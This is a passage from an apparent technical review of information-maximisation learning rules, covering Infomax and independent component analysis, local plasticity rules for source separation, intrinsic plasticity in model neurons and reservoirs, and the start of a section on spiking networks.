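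Atick applied the same reasoning to colour. Red- and green-sensitive cones respond to overlapping ranges of light, so their signals are correlated. The sum of these signals is strong compared with the noise and can keep fine detail. Their difference is weaker, so the best filter removes more of its detail to preserve colour information. This loss of detail should be greater in macaques, whose two cone types have peak sensitivities about 30 nanometres apart, than in goldfish, where they are about 90 nanometres apart.

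All these filters depend only on correlations between pairs of inputs. Scrambling the phases of a photograph's spatial frequencies destroys its edges and objects but leaves its power spectrum unchanged, so the linear theory gives the same best filter gains for the photograph and the scrambled version. A network needs a nonlinear response to learn from the difference between them.

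## Learning rules for nonlinear units and independent component analysis

Suppose two independent sources each take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a network that only removes correlations may output these instead of the sources. But they are not independent, because when the sum is 2 the difference must be 0. Bell and Sejnowski (1995), in *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*, showed that units with an S-shaped response can detect such dependence and recover sources from their mixtures, using a learning rule that maximises output entropy.

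### One logistic unit

A logistic unit turns its input x into an output between 0 and 1:

y = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), with u = wx + b.

The density of outputs is the density of inputs divided by the slope of the response curve, so

H(Y) = H(X) + ⟨ln |dy/dx|⟩,

where the brackets are an average over inputs and entropy is in nats. Learning cannot change H(X). The slope is wy(1 − y), so the unit should increase the average of

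ln |w| + ln y + ln(1 − y).

When w changes, ln y changes at the rate x(1 − y) and ln(1 − y) at the rate −xy. Adding these to the 1/w from the first term, and doing the same for b, gives the learning rule:

Δw ∝ 1/w + x(1 − 2y)

Δb ∝ 1 − 2y.

The bias b rises when the output is below ½ and falls when it is above. The bias settles when the average output is ½, which places the steep part of the curve over most of the inputs. The term x(1 − 2y) is anti-Hebbian. If a large positive input drives the output close to 1, this term reduces the weight, so the unit saturates less often. On its own, it would shrink the weight towards zero and leave the output fixed at ½. The term 1/w prevents this by pushing the weight away from zero, most strongly when the weight is small.

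The resulting output is as close to uniform as a logistic curve allows. An exactly uniform output requires the response curve to match the cumulative distribution of the inputs, but the unit can only shift and stretch a curve of fixed shape. The match is often close enough. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the weight settles at about 1.75, and the output entropy is only 0.014 bits below its maximum. The match would be much worse for inputs that fall into two separate clusters, because the curve would be steepest in the gap between them.

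### From one unit to independent outputs

For a layer with as many units as inputs, u = Wx + b, and the joint entropy of the outputs is

H(Y) = H(X) + ln |det W| + Σ ⟨ln y_i(1 − y_i)⟩.

The rule for the weights becomes

ΔW ∝ (Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2y)xᵀ,

and each bias follows the same rule as before. The determinant measures how much W expands the volume of a cloud of inputs. It falls to zero if two units have parallel weights, because the outputs then collapse onto a line or a plane. The inverse matrix grows without limit as this happens, and pushes the units apart.

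Joint entropy also splits into two parts:

H(Y₁, …, Y_N) = Σ H(Y_i) − R.

R is the redundancy between the outputs, which is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise. The joint entropy is therefore highest when the outputs are independent and each is uniformly distributed. Each response curve is invertible and acts on only one unit, so R is the same for the summed inputs u as for the outputs y.

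Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the inputs are x = As, where an unknown matrix A mixes independent sources s. It looks for weights that make the outputs independent again. If it succeeds, each output carries one source, although the order, sign and scale of the sources remain arbitrary. At most one source can be Gaussian, because rotating a set of independent Gaussian signals with equal variances produces another such set, which the data cannot distinguish from the original.

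For other sources, correlations determine W only up to a rotation, and higher-order statistics are needed to determine the rotation. Lee and Sejnowski (1997), in *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources*, point out that the S-shaped curve supplies these statistics. Its Taylor series contains cubes and higher powers of u, so the product of an input and a nonlinear output depends on more than their correlation.

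### Separating voices and finding edges

Bell and Sejnowski used the rule to separate mixtures of up to ten speakers, with no information about the voices or how they were combined. A variant of the network removed unknown echoes from speech. Lee and Sejnowski later used a modified rule to separate ten recorded sounds in two passes through 55,000 samples. In each output, the strongest leftover source had 2% to 15% of the intended source's weight. These mixtures were digital. In a real room, each voice reaches each microphone with its own delay and echoes, which a single matrix of weights cannot undo.

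If the early visual system also separates its input into independent causes, the same rule should produce filters like those in the visual cortex. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, tested this on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They whitened the patches, which removed the correlations between pixels, started each of 144 units as a copy of one whitened pixel, and applied the rule to the full set of patches 30 times. Most of the filters they show responded to an edge with a particular position and orientation, much like simple cells in the primary visual cortex. One responded to overall brightness, and some to small checkerboards. Random starting weights gave similar filters, as did unwhitened patches, though learning was much slower.

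Independence constrains the filters more than decorrelation does. Principal components also decorrelate the pixels, but each one is a grating that covers the whole patch. Symmetric whitening gives identical centre-surround filters, each centred on a single pixel. Correlations alone do not determine which of these solutions to use, just as they did not determine the phase of Linsker's filters. The edge filters lie between these two extremes, and their outputs were sparser, usually near zero and occasionally large.

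Bell and Sejnowski caution that natural images may not contain a full set of independent causes, and that the algorithm may miss such a set even if it exists.

### The response curve as an assumption about the sources

The same learning rule follows from a statistical argument that never mentions information transmission. Suppose each source has the density p₀. If W undoes the mixing, the density of an input is

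p(x) = |det W| Π p₀(u_i),

and the average log-likelihood of the data is

ln |det W| + Σ ⟨ln p₀(u_i)⟩.

The joint entropy has the same form, with the slope of the response curve in place of p₀ and the constant H(X) added. As Lee and Sejnowski explain, Cardoso used this relation to show that Infomax and maximum likelihood are equivalent here. A logistic network that maximises its output entropy fits a model in which every source has the density y(1 − y), a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

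Without noise, every invertible W preserves all the information in the inputs, so preserving information cannot explain why the learned filters are edges rather than gratings. That preference comes from the response curve, which one can regard either as a limit on the neuron, with a little constant noise after it, or as an assumption about the sources. For images, the assumption is that sources are usually weak and occasionally strong. Olshausen and Field had already found similar filters in 1996 by optimising directly for sparse outputs. The edge filters are therefore good evidence that natural images have sparse structure, but weaker evidence that the visual cortex maximises information.

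A wrong guess can prevent separation altogether. The table compares two ways for a pair of logistic units to represent two sources of equal variance. It shows how far the joint entropy of each falls below the maximum, using the best scale for the weights.

| Sources | What the two units carry | Lost because outputs are not uniform (bits) | Lost to redundancy (bits) | Total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
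| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | One source each | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Laplace | Sum and difference | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Flat | One source each | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Flat | Sum and difference | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

If the sources have Laplace distributions, a fair approximation to speech, the units transmit the most information by separating them. Flat sources are better kept mixed, because a flat distribution fits the logistic curve badly, while the sum and difference of two flat sources have triangular distributions, which fit it much better. This better fit adds more information than the redundancy between the outputs removes.

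The network would not stay at the right answer even if it started there. Isomura and Toyoizumi (2016), in *A Local Learning Rule for Independent Component Analysis*, set out the conditions under which separation is stable. For sources that share one distribution, the critical condition is

⟨ψ′(u)⟩⟨u²⟩ > 1,

where ψ(u) = −d ln p₀(u)/du, which is 2y − 1 for a logistic unit. At the scale where the weights settle, the left-hand side is about 1.27 for Laplace sources but only 0.85 for flat ones.

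Extended Infomax, the modified rule in Lee and Sejnowski, lets each unit choose between two guesses. It uses the kurtosis of the unit's summed input,

⟨u⁴⟩/⟨u²⟩² − 3,

which is 0 for a Gaussian, 3 for a Laplace distribution and −1.2 for a flat one. Distributions with positive kurtosis are super-Gaussian, and those with negative kurtosis are sub-Gaussian. The rule is

ΔW ∝ [I − k tanh(u)uᵀ − uuᵀ]W,

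where I is the identity matrix and k is a diagonal matrix holding the sign of each unit's kurtosis. For a super-Gaussian output the tanh term is anti-Hebbian, and for a sub-Gaussian one it is Hebbian. Changing the sign changes the assumed source from a peaked density to one with a flat top, the average of two Gaussians centred on −1 and 1.

Lee and Sejnowski tested this on 20 mixed sources: 16 recordings of speech and other sounds, three noise signals with a flat distribution and one with a Gaussian distribution. After 50 passes through the data, all 20 were clearly separated in a listening test. They and their colleagues also used the method to remove eye movements, muscle activity and mains interference from recordings of brain waves. The exact density of a source evidently matters much less than whether it is more or less peaked than a Gaussian.

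### What each rule has to transmit

For two units, the inverse in Bell and Sejnowski's original rule is easy to write out. The change in the weight from input 1 to unit 1 contains the term

w₂₂/(w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁).

Updating this synapse would require the value of w₂₂, the strength of a connection between a different input and a different unit. In the image network, the update to each of the 20,736 weights would depend on nearly all the others. The rule cannot drop the term, because nothing else stops the weights from shrinking or the units from becoming alike.

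Amari and colleagues avoided the inverse by multiplying the whole gradient by WᵀW. In terms of ψ, this gives

ΔW ∝ [I − ψ(u)uᵀ]W.

Multiplying the gradient by WᵀW does not change the solutions, and each small step still increases the entropy. This natural gradient measures a step relative to the current weights, so the same absolute change is a larger step when the weights are small. It also makes learning independent of how the sources were mixed. If K = WA is the overall effect of mixing and unmixing, then ΔK ∝ [I − ψ(u)uᵀ]K, which does not contain A separately. Bell and Sejnowski report that, on data with correlations left in, this version converges several orders of magnitude faster than the original.

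The natural gradient is still not local. For a single weight it reads

Δw_ij ∝ w_ij − ψ(u_i) Σ_k w_kj u_k.

The sum requires every unit to send its activity back to input j through a connection as strong as the forward one. This is the weight transport problem again, although the signals travel back through only one layer. Bell and Sejnowski also derived the rule for a network with feedback connections between its units, and found that this rule needs a similar backward pass.

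Linsker obtained the inverse from the activity of the network itself in 1997. The method reuses the lateral connections of the two-phase algorithm, which let the units settle at v = C⁻¹u, where C = ⟨uuᵀ⟩. Since x = W⁻¹u, the average Hebbian product of settled activity and input is

⟨vxᵀ⟩ = C⁻¹⟨uuᵀ⟩(Wᵀ)⁻¹ = (Wᵀ)⁻¹.

Each synapse can therefore follow Bell and Sejnowski's rule by using v_i x_j in place of the entry that is not available locally. Learning needs no separate noise phase because the network has no noise entropy to subtract.

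However, the units have to exchange activity through N × N lateral connections, which must also learn, and they have to settle before the input changes. Isomura and Toyoizumi's equations imply that, for Laplace sources, the units must settle roughly four times faster than the sources fluctuate. Otherwise the separating solution disappears and the weights shrink to zero. Even when the units settle fast enough, weights that start too small shrink to zero, and weights that start too large can grow without limit.

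Their own proposal, the error-gated Hebbian rule, replaces all this traffic with one number that every synapse receives:

Δw_ij ∝ [E₀ − E(u)] ψ(u_i) x_j, with E(u) = −Σ ln p₀(u_i).

E(u) measures how surprising the whole layer's activity would be if the outputs were already independent sources. Learning is Hebbian, strengthening the current pattern, when E(u) is below the constant E₀, and anti-Hebbian when it is above. For Laplace sources with a variance of 1, the factor in brackets is N + 1 − √2 Σ|u_i|, so with two units, learning switches from strengthening to weakening when Σ|u_i| exceeds about 2.1.

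The rule reduces the average of (E(u) − E₀)². Outputs that share a source tend to be surprising at the same moments, which makes E(u) fluctuate more, so making them independent reduces the fluctuations. Setting E₀ high enough prevents the network from keeping E(u) steady by silencing its outputs. Near a solution, this objective approximates that of Bell and Sejnowski's rule.

Computing the signal requires one connection from each unit to a common pool and one back, or 288 fixed connections for 144 units. Isomura and Toyoizumi suggest that neuromodulators, the transmitter GABA or glial signals could carry it. *A Normative and Biologically Plausible Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis* (2021) derives a different network that also adjusts plasticity according to total output activity. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009) take another local approach, combining synaptic learning with changes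 in excitability and adaptive inhibition.

Isomura and Toyoizumi compared their error-gated rule with earlier ones on pairs of mixed sources. Like the natural gradient, it always separated them, while three other local rules, including Linsker's, succeeded or failed depending on the starting weights or the mixing matrix. In another test, 32 units received mixtures of only two sources. Every unit came to represent one source or the other under the error-gated rule, but the sources stayed mixed under the other rules, including the natural gradient. This duplication would be useful in a noisy network. *Error-Gated Hebbian Rule* (Isomura and Toyoizumi, 2018) added a parameter that lets the same network also find principal components.

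The error-gated rule still depends on a guess about the sources' distribution, p₀. When Isomura and Toyoizumi mixed three photographs of cats with an image of white noise, a flat p₀ worked better than a Laplace one, because the brightness of whole photographs is usually sub-Gaussian. Scaling to larger networks may be a greater difficulty. Learning took longer as the number of sources rose from two to ten, and Bell and Sejnowski used 144 units to learn edge filters. In a layer that large, a single sum over all the units contains little information about any one unit's contribution.

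### Sources that are not independent

Real sources are often correlated, in which case forcing the outputs to be independent gives the wrong answer. In *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation*, Bozkurt, Gorguner and colleagues (2026) instead require the outputs to lie within a known set and spread out as far as possible inside it. For two sources distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, that set is a square. A copy rotated by 45 degrees fits inside the square only if it shrinks to half the area, which lowers the entropy by one bit. The limits on the outputs thus identify the sources, and the network needs only variances and covariances.

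Maximising the determinant of the output covariance would again require an inverse. Bozkurt and colleagues replace its logarithm with an approximation. Apart from a small constant that keeps the variances above zero, the network minimises

−Σ ln v_i + ½ Σ_{i≠j} c_ij²/(v_i v_j),

where v_i is the variance of output i and c_ij is the covariance of outputs i and j. The approximation works best when correlations are weak. For two outputs with a correlation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 nats instead of the exact 0.29.

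For each input, the outputs first settle under three influences. Each unit moves away from its own average, receives inhibition from units that tend to be active with it, and stays close to the value that its feedforward input predicts. The feedforward weights then change by

Δw_ij ∝ (y_i − Σ_k w_ik x_k)x_j.

The term in brackets could be available inside one neuron as the difference between activity in its cell body and in its dendrites. The lateral weights follow the product of the two units' activities, each measured from its average. The strength of the inhibition is harder to justify as local because it also depends on both units' variances. Replacing this dependence with a constant made the network somewhat less resistant to correlated sources, but it still worked.

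In simulations with five sources, ten mixtures and 100,000 samples, Bozkurt and colleagues raised the correlation between sources from 0 to 0.5. The original Infomax method's performance fell rapidly, while both versions of the new network continued to perform well. A method that used the exact determinant and all the data at once performed best. The new network also separated three real sounds with errors below 1% of the signal's power, and learned edge-like filters from natural images.

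Its performance can depend heavily on parameter settings and on the number of mixtures available. It also requires the set that the sources occupy to be specified in advance, such as a square or a set that favours sparse activity. This is an assumption about the limits of the sources, in place of the assumption about their probability densities built into Bell and Sejnowski's response curve.

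## Rules that adjust a neuron's own excitability

The learning rules described so far change the connections between units, but a neuron can also change its own gain or threshold, which is called intrinsic plasticity. In 1999, Desai and colleagues kept cultured cortical neurons from firing for two days. These neurons then fired faster than untreated ones when injected with current. Their sodium currents, which drive spikes, were about a third larger, and their persistent potassium currents, which oppose spikes, were about a third smaller. Butko and Triesch cite this experiment as an example of intrinsic plasticity in *Exploring the Role of Intrinsic Plasticity for the Learning of Sensory Representations*.

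The usual explanation for changes in a neuron's excitability is that they regulate its average activity. The neuron becomes more excitable when it receives too little input and less excitable when it receives too much. Under the Infomax principle, the goal would be to bring the neuron's whole distribution of firing rates closer to the most informative one. A neuron could do this to some extent by adjusting both its gain and its threshold.

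### Ion channels that fit the response curve

Stemmler and Koch (1999), in *How voltage-dependent conductances can adapt…*, worked out how ion channels could do this. Their model neuron has a cell body that produces spikes and a dendrite that receives input. The channels in the cell body stay fixed, but the dendrite's calcium and potassium channels can change in number, in the voltage at which they open, and in how sharply they open.

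Each time a stimulus arrives, the learning rule strengthens the conductances that make the firing rate more sensitive to that stimulus. Frequent stimuli therefore have the most influence, and the response curve becomes steepest around them. A second term in the rule, which acts only at extreme voltages, keeps the firing rate within its limits.

Stemmler and Koch derived a rule for changing each conductance without information about the others. This is possible because the voltage already reflects the combined effect of all the conductances, and because when the neuron fires regularly, the average current flowing into the cell body must equal the current that the spikes discharge.

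Stemmler and Koch's *Information Maximization in Single Neurons* describes a simulation in which each input lasted 200 milliseconds and had a strength drawn from a Gaussian distribution. After about 11 simulated minutes, the neuron fired at all rates between 22 and 59 spikes per second almost equally often. With 5 milliseconds of random jitter in the spike times, the information in its firing rate had tripled to 10.7 bits per second, or about 2.1 bits per stimulus, which is enough to distinguish roughly four input strengths. When they limited the mean rate instead of the range, the most informative distribution of rates became exponential.

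The model also predicts that a single neuron should make its response curve shallower when stimuli become more variable around the same mean, even if its average firing rate has not changed. Regulation of average activity does not predict this change.

### Triesch's rule

Triesch's 2005 rule replaces the ion channels with two parameters. A unit with total synaptic input x has the output

y = 1/(1 + e^(−(ax + b))),

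where a is the gain and b is the bias. The target distribution is an exponential with mean μ, which has the highest entropy for that mean. Neumann, Strub and Steil (2012), in *Intrinsic Plasticity via Natural Gradient Descent with Application to Drift Compensation*, derive the rule from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the unit's output distribution and this target. In nats, the divergence is

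D = −H(Y) + ⟨y⟩/μ + ln μ.

Minimising D therefore means maximising the output entropy, in nats, minus the average output divided by μ. If μ is 0.1, raising the average output by 0.01 reduces D only if the entropy rises by more than 0.1 nats.

Bell and Sejnowski's logistic unit already maximises the output entropy, so only the charge for activity is new. Leaving out the terms that learning cannot change, the unit should increase the average of

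ln a + ln y + ln(1 − y) − y/μ.

When b changes, y changes at the rate y(1 − y), so the energy budget adds −y(1 − y)/μ to their bias rule, 1 − 2y:

Δb ∝ 1 − 2y − y(1 − y)/μ = 1 − (2 + 1/μ)y + y²/μ.

The same term, multiplied by x, joins the gain rule:

Δa ∝ 1/a + x[1 − (2 + 1/μ)y + y²/μ].

Without the terms in 1/μ, the target would be uniform. The table shows how the added term affects the bias when μ is 0.1.

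| Output y | Bias change for a uniform target | Added by the energy budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.05 | +0.9 | −0.475 | +0.425 |
| 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Any output above about 0.09 lowers the bias. The added term is largest at y = 0.5, where the curve is steepest and a small drop in bias reduces activity the most. The term shrinks to zero as y approaches 1, because a saturated unit would hardly fire less if its bias fell slightly.

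Individual outputs keep raising and lowering the bias, but these changes cancel on average once the unit reaches its target. An exponential distribution with mean μ has a mean square of 2μ², so the average change in bias is 1 − (2 + 1/μ)μ + 2μ²/μ, which is zero. The rule uses only the unit's own current values of x, y and a, so the distribution of inputs does not have to be stored.

A logistic output cannot exceed 1, so the unit can at best match the target exponential distribution cut off at 1. Wardermann and Steil, in *Intrinsic plasticity for reservoir learning algorithms*, calculated how this cut-off changes the mean. By their formula, it makes almost no difference when μ is 0.1 but lowers the mean output to 0.34 when μ is 0.5.

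### What two parameters can and cannot fit

Like Bell and Sejnowski's unit, this one can only shift and stretch a logistic curve, so for each value of μ it can perfectly convert only one shape of input distribution. When μ is 0.1, that shape has a single hump with a longer tail towards low inputs.

Gaussian inputs are close enough to give a good fit. Triesch's *Synergies between Intrinsic and Synaptic Plasticity in Individual Model Neurons* tests them with another version of intrinsic plasticity, in which the unit keeps running averages of y and y² and adjusts its threshold and gain until these equal μ and 2μ². When μ is 0.1 and the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the gain settles at about 1.1, and the unit reaches half its maximum output at 2.4 standard deviations above the average input.

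With these settings, about 5% of outputs exceed 0.3, as they would under the exponential. The fit is worse for low outputs, with 13% below 0.02 instead of 18%. The distribution peaks near 0.02 and falls to zero below that, because a logistic curve never quite reaches zero. Many of the neurons Treves and colleagues analysed also had fewer silent intervals than an exponential distribution would give. This resemblance is weak evidence that real neurons adapt this way, since a smooth response curve and bell-shaped input would produce it without learning.

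Other inputs are harder to fit. The ideal curve becomes infinitely steep as x approaches 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and is a straight line for exponential inputs. Separate clusters of inputs are also a problem, as they are for a uniform target. Neumann and colleagues tested one, two and three clusters as well as evenly spread inputs, and the output distributions were visibly different.

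A better learning algorithm would not remove this limit. In *Intrinsic Plasticity via Natural Gradient Descent*, Neumann and Steil compared the ordinary gradient with the natural gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the output distribution. For Gaussian inputs, both ended at the same parameters, but the ordinary gradient took a path about 35% longer than a straight line to the best parameters, compared with about 7% for the natural gradient.

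Two parameters are enough to correct for shifts and changes of scale. If every input doubles, halving the gain restores the old outputs exactly. Neumann and colleagues adjusted these parameters to compensate for drift in sensors, where a network trained in the laboratory must keep working as its inputs change and nobody can supply the correct answers again. The standard rule compensated only partly. It can also become unstable when large inputs require a small gain a, because the term 1/a becomes very large. With a gain of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, that term alone adds 0.1 in one step, ten times the gain. Their improved method uses the natural gradient and gradually transfers changes in gain to the synaptic weights, which keeps the gain close to 1.

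### Combining intrinsic plasticity with Hebbian synapses

A linear unit with Hebbian synapses and a weight vector of fixed length learns the first principal component of its inputs. Triesch showed that adding intrinsic plasticity changes what the unit learns. When the target distribution of firing rates is exponential, most inputs barely activate the unit and a few activate it strongly. Hebbian weight changes are proportional to the output, so those few inputs dominate learning.

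Suppose half the inputs are at one point, c₁, and half at another, c₂, and the weights start slightly closer to c₁. If intrinsic plasticity is much faster than synaptic learning, c₁ produces all the outputs above the median, which average 1.69μ, and c₂ produces the rest, which average 0.31μ. The weights therefore settle in the direction of

1.69c₁ + 0.31c₂,

and the value of μ makes no difference. With 1,000 such points, the tenth that activate the unit most supply about a third of the total contribution to the weights.

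When inputs have many dimensions, the unit therefore tends to find directions along which they are usually weak and occasionally strong. Independent component analysis with a logistic response curve favours the same directions. Its response curve serves as an assumption about the sources, and the exponential target has a similar role in Triesch's rule, although Triesch derived that target from an energy budget.

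Triesch tested the combination on images of horizontal and vertical bars. Each of the 20 possible bars on a 10 × 10 grid appeared independently with probability 0.1, and a pixel where two bars crossed was no brighter than the rest of either bar. A single unit learned to respond to one bar, even when intrinsic plasticity was slower than synaptic learning. It still learned a single bar when Triesch reduced μ from 0.05 to 0.00001, but it learned a mixture of bars when μ was above about 0.15.

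In Butko and Triesch, a population of 20 units had to learn all the bars. The most active unit made a Hebbian change, and the rest made weaker anti-Hebbian changes so that they would not learn the same bar. With μ at 0.1, the units found all 20 bars in 19 of 20 runs. At 0.05 some units duplicated others, and at 0.2 some responded to several bars. The best of these targets, 0.1, matched how often each bar appeared. If μ represented only a metabolic limit, there would be no reason for it to match the frequency of the features a unit should learn.

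They also trained 225 units on patches of natural images and made each winning unit influence its neighbours' learning. The units developed filters for oriented edges, and neighbouring units preferred similar orientations, as in the primary visual cortex. On average, one unit's activity still provided only 3% of the maximum possible information about another's.

*Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons* (Savin, Joshi and Triesch, 2010) extended the approach to neurons that fire individual spikes. The model neuron fires with a probability that rises with its voltage, and intrinsic plasticity adjusts three parameters of this response curve. The synapses follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if its input spike comes just before the neuron fires and weakens it if the order is reversed. Another process keeps the sum of the weights constant.

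A single neuron extracted one Laplace source from a mixture of two, learned one bar, and developed an edge filter from natural images. It could also learn a bar when all inputs fired at the same average rate and only the correlations between their spikes showed where the bars were. Ten neurons with adaptive inhibition between them learned different bars, provided the inhibitory connections changed faster than the feedforward ones.

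Learning depended on intrinsic plasticity continuing to adjust the response curve as the weights changed. When Savin and colleagues fixed the curve at the settings that a successful neuron had reached after learning, the neuron failed to learn a bar, even in a much longer simulation. Early in learning, when the weights are random, the total input is roughly Gaussian. Intrinsic plasticity raises the threshold so high that only the largest inputs produce much firing, which gives Hebbian learning a small set of inputs to strengthen.

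In the second experiment, intrinsic plasticity controlled only the average firing rate, which was not enough for the neuron to learn the task reliably. The neuron failed with one setting and sometimes succeeded after further tuning.

### Tuning random networks

A recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, can retain traces of past inputs. Reservoir computing keeps these connections random and fixed, and trains only a readout that combines the units' activities into an answer. This makes training fast, but performance varies from one random network to the next. Intrinsic plasticity can tune the network to its inputs without labelled examples.

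Wardermann and Steil tested Triesch's rule on a standard prediction task in which each value depends on the previous ten values and on a random input. In networks of 100 units, the rule reduced the lowest test error, relative to the variance of the correct values, from 0.163 to 0.110. Each figure averages the best results that only three random networks reached during training. Performance was almost the same for all values of μ above 0.2. Wardermann and Steil suggest that the rule helps by keeping every unit's activity within a useful range, which would not require an exact exponential distribution.

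A reservoir's state should depend only on recent inputs, so that two copies with different starting states become identical when they receive the same signal. An unsuitable gain can destroy this property and make the reservoir useless. Wardermann and Steil found no case where intrinsic plasticity did so, and in one test the normalised difference between two copies stayed below 10⁻²⁷. But they did not prove that the property always survives, and the gains could grow beyond the range where a known theorem guarantees it.

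Obst and Boedecker (2013), in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, question the choice of target. Artificial reservoirs usually have no energy budget, so the maximum-entropy distribution for outputs within a fixed range is uniform. In practice, many reservoirs use units with outputs between −1 and 1 and a Gaussian target. Verstraeten, Schrauwen and Stroobandt, in *Adapting reservoirs to get Gaussian distributions*, obtain this target by fixing the variance of the outputs, and the software library ReservoirPy includes it for units with a hyperbolic tangent response. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the bias rule is

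Δb ∝ −2y − (y − μ)(1 − y²)/σ².

The first term alone would make the target distribution uniform. As in Triesch's rule, the constraint adds one term, which here pulls the output towards the mean.

A more informative distribution at each unit does not guarantee a better memory for the whole network. Dasgupta and colleagues (2013) cite a comparison in which networks where each unit passes its signal to exactly one other could recall more of their past inputs than networks with conventional intrinsic plasticity. Triesch's rule maximises the information that a unit's output carries about its current total input. The connections, which the rule does not change, largely determine how long the network retains that information.

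If the units are binary, it can be enough for intrinsic plasticity to regulate their average activity, because a binary unit's average determines its whole output distribution. Obst and Boedecker describe a self-organising network in which each unit raises its threshold after firing and lowers it after silence, while other rules adjust the synapses. The network predicted sequences of letters much better than fixed random networks did. Without the threshold rule, some units fired almost constantly and others were nearly silent.

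Zhang and Li (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Intrinsic Plasticity for Online Unsupervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, derived a rule for spiking neurons that targets an exponential distribution of firing rates. They used a formula for the firing rate that a constant input produces to adjust two properties of the neuron's membrane. In a spiking reservoir, the rule improved recognition of spoken letters by 6% for one speaker and, at best, by more than 16% for several speakers, and it outperformed two earlier intrinsic plasticity rules. It improved classification of street scenes by a little over 2%. They present the rule mainly as an engineering method. It requires a neuron to change its electrical capacitance, which experimenters have not observed.

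### Oscillation and chaos

Intrinsic plasticity can behave very differently when a network has no outside input. The rule can never settle on a steady output, because a steady output has a distribution with no spread, which is as far as possible from an exponential. Marković and Gros studied the resulting behaviour in *Intrinsic adaptation in autonomous recurrent neural networks* (2011), starting with a single unit that receives its own output as input.

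At first the bias adjusts until the output y* makes the bias change zero. The expression in square brackets in the gain rule is then zero too, which leaves only 1/a, so the gain keeps growing. The steady state becomes unstable when the gain passes

a_c = 1/[y*(1 − y*)],

because each trip round the loop then amplifies any small disturbance. For a target average of 0.25, y* is about 0.21 and the critical gain is about 6.1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gain of 1 would take roughly 1,800 steps to reach it. The output then switches between high and low levels, and a slower learning rate only delays this. According to *Self-organized chaos through polyhomeostatic optimization* (2010), an earlier paper by the same pair, adaptation at any finite rate also destroys all the stable states of a network.

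Marković and Gros then simulated networks of 1,000 units with random connections. When most connections were excitatory, the units oscillated together. When excitation and inhibition were balanced, a low target average produced bursts of chaotic activity separated by quiet periods, and a higher target produced continuous chaos. The chaotic networks came closest to the target distribution because a unit's input then depended least on its own recent output. Adding random input to the self-connected unit also stopped its regular oscillation and improved the fit.

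In the chaotic state, the units of these networks nearly achieve the output distribution that should maximise information, yet they convey nothing about the outside world because no external signal reaches them. The output distribution alone therefore cannot show that a network is transmitting information about its surroundings. Wardermann and Steil's reservoirs remained stable while receiving a steady stream of varied input, which can provide the variation that the rule would otherwise create through instability. A network with weak or repetitive input could be more likely to become unstable.

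### Learning the usual strength of a stimulus

Triesch's rule removes information about the overall strength of a neuron's input. If all the inputs double in strength, the gain halves and the outputs return to their previous values. But brightness or loudness can help identify a stimulus. Monk, Savin and Lücke propose in *Neurons Equipped with Intrinsic Plasticity Learn Stimulus Intensity Statistics* that intrinsic plasticity learns how strong a neuron's preferred stimuli usually are.

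In their model, each neuron c represents one class of stimulus. Its weights W_cd describe the pattern and add up to 1, and its excitability λ_c describes the typical total intensity. If x_d is the activity of input d, the neuron's drive is

I_c = Σ_d x_d ln(λ_c W_cd) − λ_c.

The neurons compete, and the activity s_c of each one is approximately the probability that the stimulus belongs to its class. The excitability then changes by

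Δλ_c ∝ s_c(Σ_d x_d − λ_c).

Active neurons therefore move their excitability towards the total intensity of the current stimulus. Over time, λ_c becomes the average intensity of the stimuli the neuron responds to. Monk and colleagues derived this rule by fitting a statistical model of the stimuli, without using an energy budget or a target distribution for the output.

One test used images of dull and shiny spheres with the same shape and position. One neuron learned an average total intensity of about 620 for the dull spheres, and another learned about 720 for the shiny ones. By the equations above, an image with a total intensity of 720 favours the shiny class by about 2,000 to 1, even though the two neurons have identical patterns of weights. On images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3, a network that learned intensities classified more digits correctly than one that did not. Scaling every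 image to the same brightness, a common first step in training, would have removed these differences in intensity.

Monk and colleagues expect their rule to be hard to distinguish from Triesch's in experiments, because theirs controls a neuron's input, Triesch's controls its output, and input and output are closely related. They point out that their model could explain why neighbouring neurons differ so much in excitability. However, Triesch's rule also gives neurons different gains and thresholds if their inputs differ.

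A clearer test, based on the equations, would be to make a neuron's preferred stimulus permanently brighter. Under Triesch's rule, the response to the brighter stimulus should fall as the neuron adapts. In Monk and colleagues' model, λ_c moves towards the new intensity, so the neuron's drive from that stimulus should rise.

The biological evidence does not yet settle what intrinsic plasticity regulates. The increase in excitability after two days of silence fits both Triesch's rule and simple control of the average rate. Savin and colleagues described the experimental support for an exponential target as limited, partly because spike counts depend on the length of the counting window and do not directly reveal the underlying firing rate. Some changes even run counter to regulation. In slices of visual cortex, five minutes of rapid bursts made neurons more excitable for over an hour, whereas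 a rule that kept activity near a target would have made them less excitable.

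## Information maximisation in spiking and recurrent networks

Most of the rules described so far treat a unit's output as a single number that depends only on its current input. A real neuron produces a train of spikes, and for a few milliseconds after each one it can't fire again, however strong its input. In a recurrent network, present activity also depends on what the other units did earlier. A learning rule for these networks therefore has to add up information over time without counting any of it twice.

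For one neuron, divide time into short intervals and let y_k be 1 if the neuron fires in interval k and 0 if it doesn't. The information that the spike train carries about the inputs is the sum, over all intervals, of the average of

log₂ [P(y_k | earlier spikes, inputs) / P(y_k | earlier spikes)].

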